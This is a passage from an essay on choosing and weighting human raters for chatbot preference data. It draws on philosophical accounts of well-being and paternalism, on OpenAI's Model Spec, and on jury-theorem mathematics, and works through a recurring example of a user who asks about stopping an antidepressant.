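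Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that anyone can discover what is good for a person on Railton's account without giving up something Railton wanted. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad and feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang thinks the account becomes circular if only a fully informed David could tell that he should go, because David's good then depends on what David thinks is good. If observers infer that he should go from his present love of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, but Railton wanted it to be independent of that. And if David would come to love music only by becoming fully informed, the festival may do nothing for him as he is now.

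Railton could reply that David's love of music is a fact about him even if David doesn't know what it implies for this evening. Zhuang's argument seems more damaging to Railton's larger project of building values with authority over us out of natural facts than to the practical use of his question. A rater who knew that David owned hundreds of records could reasonably predict that he would want to hear about the festival.

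### Whether one mind can compare many lives

The most persistent objections concern the informed self's knowledge. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the theory is unworkable because nobody could have the knowledge it requires. Sobel claimed that some lives are impossible to evaluate without experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In a later article, Sobel recalled the example of a person who had already experienced several possible first kisses and so could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone.

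The informed self might live each possible life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel considered this the most plausible arrangement, but remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. The process might also drive the informed self mad. Even if it didn't, someone used to far greater knowledge and ability might judge that the ordinary person was better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives after severe brain damage.

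Another difficulty is that a person's outlook changes, so she has a different informed self at each stage of life, and these selves may disagree. The antidepressant user's informed self today might accept a higher risk of relapse for the sake of a clear head, while her informed self in the middle of a relapse next spring might think that a terrible choice. The essay by crazy88 discusses a possible remedy adapted from an idea of Nick Bostrom's. A simulation would produce several informed versions of the person, which would vote and trade with one another like members of a parliament. This produces an answer, but someone still has to decide which versions to include.

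The writer gwern reconstructed Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism* and found that much of it depends on assuming that the informed self must never err. Without that assumption, an informed self with imperfect memories of other lives can still be useful. The same survey describes a reply by Stephen Campbell, who argues that the informed self could compare lives two at a time and produce a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. People can rank ice cream flavours in a similar way, even though tasting one affects how they taste the next.

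The objection is strongest for choices that would make someone into a different person, such as whether to have children. It is weaker for many medical choices. The antidepressant user has been depressed, has been well on the drug, and was presumably well before she took it. This experience can't tell her exactly what each outcome would be like, but it gives her a good basis for imagining them.

### The authority of the informed self

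Connie Rosati objects that even if a fully informed self were possible, the actual person might have no reason to listen to that self. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article of that year, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has to empathise with her friends to understand how this feels to them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care that a more empathetic version of her wants her to be kinder. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

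Railton's version can handle the pie example, since an adviser who knows that the person hates chocolate would recommend something else. It does less well with the friends example, because the informed self wants something for the actual woman based on a capacity she lacks, and she can reasonably say that the adviser isn't really her. Shemmer adds another of Rosati's worries, that becoming fully informed could change someone so much that she acquired repugnant traits.

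Rosati also doubted that a fully informed self could have a settled character. She thought that someone who fully appreciated both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be so changeable that no independent personality would remain to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati raises serious difficulties but does not prove such a person impossible. He also thinks Rosati might accept a theory that required people to know only as much as they can know.

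Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of Rosati's arguments, that the theory ties people to their current motives and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu responds that people's ideals for themselves are among their motives. If the woman wishes she were kinder, advice from a kinder version of herself appeals to a motive she already has.

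Rosati herself was willing to give the informed self authority when its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the actual person to seek better information. This condition is useful for judging chatbot answers. The antidepressant user asked whether she could just stop, so facts about the effects of stopping bear directly on her concern. A rater who thought the user should become more patient would have a weaker claim on her attention.

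### Does more information improve a desire?

Don Loeb questioned whether a desire formed under full information is an improvement. Fumagalli quotes his complaint that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's motives should bear on that person's good. The objection applies even to what the counterpart would want for the actual person, so Railton's step doesn't avoid it. Loeb also raised practical difficulties, which gwern summarises. Learning everything relevant might take many lifetimes, and the verdict could keep changing as more information came in. Counting only what the science of the day had established would have the odd result that a person's good depended on when she lived.

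Information can also change a desire without correcting any mistake. In Allan Gibbard's example, someone who vividly pictures what goes on inside other diners as they digest their food might lose her wish to eat in company. Yet it is hard to believe that dinner with friends had never been good for her.

David Enoch asked the more basic question of why desires should be corrected at all. People change a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong and there would be no reason to change the battery. Enoch argued that the same applies to desires. If desiring things makes them good for us, correcting our desires seems pointless. Correcting them makes sense if they only track what is good for us, but then what is good for us doesn't depend on our desires.

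Sobel had criticised full-information theories himself, but in 2009 he defended them. He argued that a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option as it is. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best would have her cleanse her palate between flavours. The testers could design this without a view on which flavour should win, because their only aim would be for her to taste each one properly. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available, despite his own and others' objections.

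His defence also helps with Gibbard's diner, although Sobel doesn't discuss her. The facts about digestion reveal almost nothing about what the dinner would be like for her, so leaving them out would not give her a false picture of it. An expert who supplies information to a user should apply the same standard. A psychiatrist can discourage a user from stopping a medication by dwelling on the most frightening withdrawal case she has seen. Even if every detail is true, the user will have a less accurate picture of the options than before unless the psychiatrist adds how rare such cases are.

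### A more modest standard

In a 2025 defence published in *Philosophy of Science*, Fumagalli drops the requirement of full information. He separates the preferences people happen to have from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and considered judgement, and from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He regards ideal preferences as an untenable basis for welfare and treats the objections of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb as objections to that extreme version, not to a theory of informed preferences, which doesn't require anyone to experience many different lives.

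Critics reply that observers have no reliable way to work out what a confused person would prefer if informed, or even to show that such a preference exists. Some economists call the attempt "preference purification", and their dispute over it is part of the debate about paternalism. Fumagalli answers that researchers can often check, by asking factual questions to find out whether people understood their options and by looking for a stable core in people's choices.

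He draws on a method developed by the economist Douglas Bernheim. A choice counts as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options despite having correct information available, and would have chosen differently had she understood them. If she understood the options and her choice still changes with the presentation, the method doesn't determine which option is better for her. For example, the antidepressant user made a mistake if she had a leaflet about withdrawal in a drawer, chose A because she believed that stopping had no effects, and would have chosen B had she known better. But if she understood the effects and chose A when the answer opened with sympathy and B when it opened with symptoms, a developer shouldn't treat either choice as decisive.

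Another objection comes from Daniel Hausman, whom Fumagalli quotes: finding out what people would prefer if informed is different from finding out what is good for them. Hausman treats preferences only as evidence of welfare, and as good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Fumagalli replies that these conditions are often not met, and that checking whether preferences are reliable evidence usually requires some theory of welfare.

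A developer choosing raters doesn't need to settle that dispute. The LessWrong essay makes a similar point about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A definition of value has to be right in every case, but a method of finding out what someone values can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If informed preferences usually indicate what is good for people, they are worth estimating on either view.

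The more modest theory is easier to defend, but someone still has to decide how much information is enough. Fumagalli accepts that the amount can vary with the person and the choice. For the antidepressant user, a reasonable minimum would probably include the risks of withdrawal and relapse, and the alternatives to stopping. She doesn't need to know how the drug binds to its receptors.

### What the psychiatrist can contribute

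Suppose the side effect the user most dislikes is drowsiness, and that 20 of 100 patients like her relapse within a year if they stay on the drug, compared with 35 if they taper off. To be alert again, she would accept up to 20 additional relapses per 100 patients. The psychiatrist would accept no more than five. Tapering adds 15, so the user would choose to taper and the psychiatrist would keep her on the drug, even though they agree on all the facts.

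Suppose the model also produces an Answer C, which urges the user to stay on the drug for at least another six months. The psychiatrist can now offer three quite different things.

She can tell the user the two relapse rates, that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and that a lower dose or a different drug might relieve the drowsiness. These facts are a strong argument against Answer A, which would leave the user with a false picture of what stopping involves. An informed-desire theory fully supports her role in supplying them, because missing information is what separates the user from her informed self. But these facts don't show whether B or C is better.

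The psychiatrist can also predict which answer the user would want if she knew all this. The correct prediction is B, because 15 is less than 20. To make it, the psychiatrist has to know how much the user values alertness, which she can't learn from pharmacology. The psychiatrist could ask the user, or draw on what patients with similar priorities chose once they understood the risks. The theory supports good predictions from anyone. A sister who has listened to the user complain for months about feeling foggy might predict better than the psychiatrist if somebody gave her the relapse figures.

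Raters usually see only the prompt, so they are predicting for everyone who might have typed it. If 60 of every 100 such users would taper once informed and 40 would stay on the drug, B is the better guess, but a label of "B" alone doesn't record that the other 40 would choose differently. An answer that explained both courses and included a question about what mattered most to the user would probably serve more of them than either B or C.

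Finally, the psychiatrist can report her own preference, and may choose C because she would stay on the drug herself. Under an informed-desire theory, this choice carries no weight as a judgment about what is good for the user, because it reflects her limit of five extra relapses rather than the user's limit of 20.

The psychiatrist's preference may still reflect information she hasn't shared. Perhaps she accepts so little risk because she has seen people lose their jobs because of relapses, and the user has never considered this. In that case she should tell the user. If the user then lowered her limit from 20 to 10, C would become the better answer, because the user's informed preference would favour it. If the user understood and kept her limit at 20, the two would then differ only in their values, and the psychiatrist's credentials would not make her values a better guide to the user's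 welfare.

A developer could ask the expert three separate questions rather than for a single choice: what each answer gets wrong or leaves out, which answer the user would want if she knew that, and which answer the expert prefers. Other specialists can check the claimed errors and omissions against the evidence. Researchers can test the expert's prediction of the user's choice by telling real users about those flaws and seeing which answer they choose, though Railton warned that giving people information can disturb the preferences one is trying to measure.

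The theory also covers only the user's own good. If the user has small children who would suffer during a relapse, the psychiatrist may have an excellent reason to favour C for their sake. The psychiatrist should say that this reason concerns the children, so that nobody records it as a judgment about what is best for the user.

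## Arguments about authority and paternalism

Even if a developer knows what each rater can contribute, it still has to determine how much to let them decide. A psychiatrist may be right about withdrawal, and may even correctly predict what most informed users would want, but still have no right to choose for them. Philosophers discuss this partly as a question of authority (who is entitled to decide) and partly as a question of paternalism (when someone may override another person's choice for that person's own good).

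### Three roles for a rater

Coyne calls the three roles a rater can play extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, a rater stands in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. She should pick the answer they would have picked, even if she thinks they are wrong, and they have no reason to keep any judgment of hers that they disagree with. In the evidence role, a rater may know something the designers don't, so it would be irrational for them to ignore her just because she disagrees. Her evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

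In the authority role, designers must follow the raters' judgments because of who the raters are, whether or not those judgments are correct. Coyne thinks a lone rater never has this authority, but a group can if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to accept their decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature. He also places jury learning in this category, a method in which a developer specifies which groups' judgments should decide a case.

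Each role calls for different raters and different ways of handling their judgments:

| Role | Whom to select | How to check their work | How to combine their judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Compare them with the designers' own labels or with one another | A single label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Compare them with one another | A single label is usually enough |
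| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Avoid both comparisons | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Avoid both comparisons | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

Suppose a community is split 60–40 over whether a joke is offensive. Two raters drawn at random from it will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely above the 50% expected if both answered by coin toss. A developer who treated this disagreement as poor work and removed the minority raters would get more consistent data that misrepresented the community.

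The wording of the instructions also suggests which role raters have. Asking which answer best fits company policy suggests extension, while asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all suggests authority. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or her own. He suspects that vague instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree.

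### Combinations that contradict themselves

Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible. A company can't claim that its raters represent the public after screening out the ones who disagreed with its researchers. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because matching the designers' opinions is a different goal from getting the facts right. But designers sometimes want raters to apply a standard other than the designers' opinions. If they want accurate medical answers, a psychiatrist who corrects them is doing what they asked, and they should choose her for her knowledge of medicine.

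A judgment can be good evidence and also have authority. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random.

A contradictory design can also obscure who is responsible for harm. A company might advertise that independent experts or members of the public shaped its chatbot while its own staff kept control of the results. Some of the blame for a bad answer would then seem to belong to people who had no power to prevent it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes surveying more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave and changing its guidelines in response to some of the disagreements between respondents and the company. On Coyne's account, the respondents supplied evidence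 of public opinion, but they would have had authority only if OpenAI had agreed to be bound by their decisions.

### Dividing up the antidepressant question

Coyne recommends matching raters' role to the kind of question. Whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a drug is a factual matter, so raters should give evidence about the fact. Offensiveness depends on community standards, so raters should give evidence about those standards. For style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, he mostly favours extension, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to customers. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, he favours authority. Who won is a fact, but he thinks a decision to stay silent about it needs democratic input.

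The antidepressant question falls into more than one of these categories. Whether stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms is a factual question, and psychiatrists' judgments should count as evidence about it. The warmth of the answer is mostly a matter of style, although in medicine a cold answer can do harm if a frightened user stops reading before the warning. Coyne advises separating such dimensions and collecting judgments on each from suitable raters.

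Coyne acknowledges that someone must then decide how much each dimension counts. Suppose psychiatrists put Answer B two points ahead of Answer A for accuracy, and another group puts A one point ahead of B for style. If the two dimensions count equally, B wins by one point. If style counts three times as much, A wins by one point. Whoever sets the weights therefore chooses between the answers, and Coyne says this choice must also be assigned to one of the three roles. For serious risks, it would probably be safer to require the warning regardless of style than to use weights.

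Coyne's roles also leave out the question of how many extra relapses the user should risk in return for being alert again. The answer is neither a pharmacological fact nor a stylistic choice for OpenAI's designers to make. A representative panel could report how much drowsiness the public would tolerate, but the user has no duty to tolerate the same amount. Coyne describes the public's authority over how a system behaves, which is different from the user's authority over her own treatment. No method of choosing raters can transfer the user's authority to them.

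### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism* that, by definition, one person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy without his consent, and does so only because she believes it will be good for him. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. Lying to someone, or withholding information he has a right to have, can also be interference, so a doctor can be paternalistic by not telling a patient his diagnosis.

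Soft paternalism permits interference only to make sure a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In an example of Mill's, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If bystanders can't warn him because they don't speak his language, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

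Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window believing that he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A strong paternalist might restrain both. Weak paternalism could justify correcting the antidepressant user's belief that stopping has no ill effects, but only strong paternalism could justify overriding her because she cares more about alertness than a psychiatrist thinks she should.

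The case for paternalism is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, we seem to have good reason to do it. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives two common replies. The first is that a policy of allowing such interference tends to do more harm in the long run than a strict ban on it. The second is that people have a right to run their own lives, which paternalism violates even when it turns out well.

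### Correcting, withholding and steering

Training on expert preferences isn't paternalistic in itself. It depends on what the experts' preferences lead the chatbot to do.

Answer B responds to the user's question, corrects a false belief about stopping suddenly, and leaves her as free to stop as she was before. It doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition, because giving her accurate information about a decision she is making doesn't interfere with her autonomy.

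Expert ratings can lead a chatbot to withhold an option from users. Suppose psychiatrists mark down every answer that mentions tapering off a medication, because they fear that users will try it without a prescriber. The chatbot learns to leave tapering out, and a user believes that she can only stop at once or carry on. If she has a right to know about tapering, withholding it is paternalistic, even if the motive is kind.

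Dworkin's definition of paternalism depends on motive. If the psychiatrists had marked those answers down only for being too long, nobody would have acted paternalistically, but the user would be just as ignorant. A reward model fitted to their choices wouldn't show their motive. A developer therefore has to ask raters for their reasons and also check what the finished chatbot leaves out.

An answer can also contain every relevant fact and still steer the user. Answer C, which urges her to stay on the drug for another six months, could devote four paragraphs to relapse and mention tapering in the last line. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this kind of influence a nudge. It changes how people see their options without removing any of them, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein argue that some such influence is unavoidable, since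 the cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. A chatbot likewise has to put something first in its answer.

But Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges only towards goals that people already have. Tapering adds 15 relapses per 100 patients, which is within this user's limit of 20, so the version of C that buries tapering steers her away from what she would choose. The same order would steer a user with a limit of 10 towards what she would choose. Raters who see only the prompt can't tell which of these users wrote it, so they should be wary of rewarding answers that push hard in either direction.

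Consent can remove the problem. A user who asks what a psychiatrist would do in her place has consented to hearing an expert's preference, so C is a fair reply if the chatbot presents it as a preference.

### Being right and being in charge

Estlund's best-known argument, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. He accepts that some people may have better political judgment than others. But to have authority over others, an expert also needs a reason that the people subject to her decisions could reasonably accept.

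This argument has little force against a single chatbot answer, which is only advice. The user can ignore Answer C, just as she can ignore her sister, and the psychiatrist's superior knowledge is an excellent reason to listen. The argument has more force against a developer who decides that no user will hear about tapering. It also has more force when a model can act as well as give advice. For example, a system that manages the user's prescriptions could block her decision by refusing to cancel one.

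Mill seems to take both sides. In *Utilitarianism*, experienced judges settle which pleasure is better. In *On Liberty* (1859), he insists that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. The two books are consistent if the judges establish only which option is better and the choice stays with the person whose life it is. Mill allowed others to reason with that person, persuade him or even beg him. A chatbot could therefore report which way of stopping the drug was preferred by most people who had tried both, provided that it left the decision to the user.

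A utilitarian who trusted the judges' verdict would still seem to have a reason to enforce it. In an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin identifies two arguments in Mill against doing so. The first is the utilitarian argument that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than outsiders do, so interference tends to make things worse. Dworkin points out that this supports only a presumption against interference, which evidence could overturn in a particular kind of case. The second is that choosing for oneself has value of its own. Mill writes that a person's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". Mill could have added that his judges depend on liberty, because nobody would have tried both alternatives if society had forbidden one of them.

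In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill proposed extra votes for the educated, arguing that a wiser person's opinion should count for more in matters that concern everyone. When a matter concerns only one person, he thought that person should follow his own opinion, however much wiser somebody else might be. For developers, this distinction supports giving experts extra weight on how a chatbot should handle questions about infectious disease, for example, but not on how much drowsiness one patient should tolerate.

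Estlund objected even to the extra votes. Educated people might share some hidden bias that does more damage than their education does good, and others could reasonably refuse to defer to them for that reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) gives an example from the coronavirus pandemic, when social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped to show that analysis of the crisis focused too much on health. Psychiatrists could have a similar blind spot for mild drowsiness, which, unlike a relapse, often doesn't bring patients back to the clinic.

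### Is there a true preference to protect?

People who want to override someone's choice often say that she doesn't really want what she chose. Economists who study decision-making have tried to make this precise by removing the effects of error from people's choices and treating what is left as their true preferences. In a 2016 article, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification" and argued that it assumes, without support from psychology, that each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, whose wishes are distorted before they become choices.

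One argument against paternalism concerns a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, she might still want whichever she saw first, because seeing cake makes it more appealing, and that isn't a mistake in reasoning. If an economist says she truly prefers fruit, that is probably the economist's own preference.

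This objection is strong against any claim that the antidepressant user "really" wants to stay on her drug, but weak against correcting her belief that stopping has no effects, because anyone can identify that mistake without knowing what she really wants.

Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, is more sympathetic to the idea of a true self, and uses two medical cases to show why it matters. In the first, a physician gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, because most of society thinks the patient's religious beliefs are mistaken. In the second, a riding accident paralyses Mr. R. from the neck down. A few days later, with his mental capacities intact, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse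 the request because it doesn't reflect the values Mr. R. has long lived by.

Ben-Moshe calls the physician's act external paternalism because it judges the patient by other people's values. He calls the intern's proposal internal paternalism because it judges Mr. R. by his own. He thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, particularly if the person could come to accept the verdict by thinking it over. But it is still paternalism, since it overrides the decision Mr. R. is making now. The evidence about his values is also uncertain, because he had never been paralysed when he spoke to his wife and had been paralysed for only a few days when he spoke to his doctors.

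The intern knew something about her patient, but a rater looking at an anonymous prompt has no record of what the user valued two years ago. If the rater rewards Answer C because she expects the user to be grateful one day, she is guessing, and may well be relying on her own values. Internal paternalism is therefore very hard to justify in preference data, even if it is sometimes defensible in patient care.

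The best case for intervening comes from adaptive preferences, which people form by lowering their hopes to fit their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine began, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers did. He read this as a sign of how little the women had learned to expect. If people stop wanting what they can't have, a policy of giving them what they want won't improve their circumstances.

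Something similar could happen to the antidepressant user. After eight years of drowsiness, she might regard it as part of her personality and ask only for tips on staying awake at work. A chatbot trained to satisfy her would give her the tips. A psychiatrist would recognise the drowsiness as a side effect and prefer an answer that suggests asking about a different drug.

This is a good reason to mention the option, but not to insist on it. Adapting to circumstances does not always distort a person's judgment. Many people who become disabled come to value lives that they, and often their doctors, had expected to be miserable. Experts adapt too, and a psychiatrist who sees drowsy patients every day may come to regard drowsiness as a minor drawback. The fairest way to find out whether the user's preference reflects only a lack of alternatives is to offer her one and see whether she wants it.

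### Lay raters are third parties too

Replacing the psychiatrist with ten crowdworkers doesn't resolve the worry about paternalism, even though crowdworkers are ordinary people like the user. A crowdworker who picks Answer A is also deciding what somebody else should hear. He won't have the withdrawal symptoms, and he knows no more than the psychiatrist does about how much this user values alertness.

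If the ten raters resemble the users, their choices are still reasonable evidence of which answers users will like at first sight. In Coyne's terms, the raters provide evidence but have no authority over anyone's treatment. They lack even the authority that Coyne would give to a panel, because a paid crowd that happened to sign up to a website isn't a representative sample of the public.

The answer that lay raters prefer can also leave the user with less control. Answer A supports her plan and omits the warning, so she would make an important decision without knowing what it involved. The raters may not have meant to manage her for her own good. If so, the omission isn't paternalistic, but it is hard to call it respectful. Answer B gives her more control over the decision, even though an expert chose it.

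### Harm to other people

Interfering with someone is paternalistic only when it is done for that person's own good. If the user drives a school bus, the dizziness that can follow suddenly stopping a medication also endangers the children on board, and a rater who prefers a firmer answer for their sake isn't being paternalistic. Mill's principle in *On Liberty* allows even compulsion to prevent harm to others, so it also allows a blunt warning.

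Dworkin uses the term "impure paternalism" for restricting one group in order to protect another. A ban on manufacturing cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. If the smokers know and accept the risks, the justification for the ban is paternalistic, whereas a law against polluting the air is justified by preventing harm to others. By the same reasoning, a rule forbidding chatbot companies to discuss tapering could be paternalistic towards patients, even though it restricts only the companies.

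Almost any choice affects somebody else, so raters could use harm to others as an excuse for judgments they would have made anyway. Developers can reduce this risk by asking raters to name who would suffer and how. Other people can check an answer such as "Passengers, if she becomes dizzy while driving." The psychiatrist knows how common dizziness is, but the public should decide how much risk passengers should bear, and Coyne's representative panel has a much better claim to settle that question than to settle the user's own trade-off.

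### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The new version is organised around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

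According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, with firm limits only where people need protection.

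OpenAI wants its models to look beyond literal instructions, but it warns that a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants puts its judgment in place of hers, "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should instead consider how she might respond to relevant information or a chance to reflect, and raise those points with her. For example, if she is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that she might regret it later. But it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

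This is close to Feinberg's version of soft paternalism, in which others may supply information and point out errors in reasoning when a choice isn't fully voluntary, but must respect a voluntary choice. It also limits how a developer should use the prediction of what an informed user would choose. The prediction can help a model decide what to tell the antidepressant user, but the model shouldn't treat it as her agreement to taper.

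The rules on context have a similar purpose. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, and that a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a standing preference. If the user asked for gentle, reassuring replies during a bad week in March, the model shouldn't assume in June that she'd rather not hear about withdrawal.

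In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI had given a broader reason for models to follow instructions. If it trained them to follow only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It can't avoid this entirely, because somebody at OpenAI still sets the hard limits. In Coyne's terms, raters who applied the Spec would be extending OpenAI's judgment. But OpenAI believes models should serve what users value, so it would have reason to choose raters who are good at recognising what users value, even if they disagree with its staff about medicine or tone.

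OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The antidepressant question becomes hard if the user reads Answer B, shows that she understands it, and replies that she will stop tonight anyway. Faithfulness to her intent and respect for her agency favour helping her stop as safely as possible. Harm minimization might favour urging her once more to call her prescriber first. A rater comparing those two replies would have to decide how much weight to give each value.

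## Mathematical models of how to weight unequal raters

Some questions that raters disagree about have a right answer, such as whether stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. For these questions, mathematicians have worked out how much each person's vote should count, based on how often that person is right. Preference data violates several of the assumptions behind their results.

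### The jury theorem and the best weights

The starting point is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It covers a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of a correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind all such theorems. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters make their mistakes independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and a very large one is almost certain to.

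Three lay raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 65% of the time. Eleven such raters do so 75% of the time, and 101 do so about 98% of the time. It takes about forty of them to match one expert who is right 90% of the time. If each rater were right only 40% of the time, larger groups would do worse, and a single rater would be the most accurate.

Condorcet's voters are all equally good. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered a group whose members want the same thing but differ in their ability to identify it, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. The best rule for such a group is a weighted vote. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, give the weight of a person who is right with probability p, on the conditions that people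 choose independently and that both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a lay rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. A rater who decides by coin toss has a weight of zero. A rater who is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other option.

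The expert therefore outvotes five lay raters who all disagree with her (their combined weight is 2.03) but not six (2.43). Adding these logarithmic weights is equivalent to multiplying odds. Her vote makes her option nine times as likely to be correct as the other. Each lay vote multiplies the odds by 1.5, so five unanimous lay raters reach odds of 7.6 and six reach 11.4. Matching her accuracy still takes forty lay raters because six seldom agree. All six are right less than 5% of the time, and a four-to-two split has a net weight of only 0.81.

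In the antidepressant example, eight of ten lay raters chose Answer A, while the other two and the psychiatrist chose Answer B. Suppose the only question were which answer is medically sounder, and the raters had the accuracies above. Two of the lay votes for A cancel the two for B, which leaves six lay votes against the psychiatrist's. A wins by 2.43 to 2.20 and has a 56% chance of being the sounder answer. This result is strange because A omits a well-known risk. The arithmetic is correct, so an assumption must be wrong, and the most doubtful one is that the raters made their mistakes independently.

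### Mistakes that raters share

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence of voters "notoriously violated". Lay raters who have never heard of antidepressant withdrawal will tend to make the same mistake about it, and adding more such raters won't correct it.

Suppose instead that one medical question in five involves a popular misconception. Lay raters are right about those questions only 20% of the time and about the rest 70% of the time, so their overall accuracy is still 60%. A very large crowd will get the ordinary questions right and those involving a misconception wrong. Its accuracy can't rise above 80%, however many people join, and the single expert still does better. This fits a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, which shows that under more defensible assumptions large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

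The eight-to-two vote also becomes much weaker evidence, because the eight may all share the misconception. It now makes A only about three times as likely as B to be correct, down from 11.4 times when mistakes were independent. If the psychiatrist is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question, her vote outweighs the raters' vote, and B has about a 75% chance of being correct.

The raters' individual accuracies are the same in both calculations, so a developer who measured only those accuracies could not choose between a verdict for A and a verdict for B. The developer would also need to know how often raters are wrong together, and the same is true for experts who share their training.

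### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Even individual accuracy is hard to measure. Berend and Sapir, in *The range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call it a very restrictive assumption that the group knows how competent each member is. To find out how often a rater is right, a developer needs questions with known answers, and nobody has written answers for most prompts.

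In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the correct answers and the raters' accuracy together. It first takes the majority label for each item as a provisional answer. It then scores each rater against the provisional answers, weights the votes by those scores, and calculates new provisional answers. It repeats the scoring and weighting until the results stop changing.

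Suppose Ruth, Omar and Pete each judge whether 100 chatbot answers are medically sound. Ruth agrees with the majority 95 times, Omar 85 times and Pete 60 times, which gives them weights of 2.94, 1.73 and 0.41. On one item, Ruth says "unsound" while Omar and Pete say "sound". Ruth's weight exceeds theirs combined, so the method estimates a 69% chance that the answer is unsound. When it re-estimates the raters' accuracy in the next round, Ruth gets most of the credit for that item.

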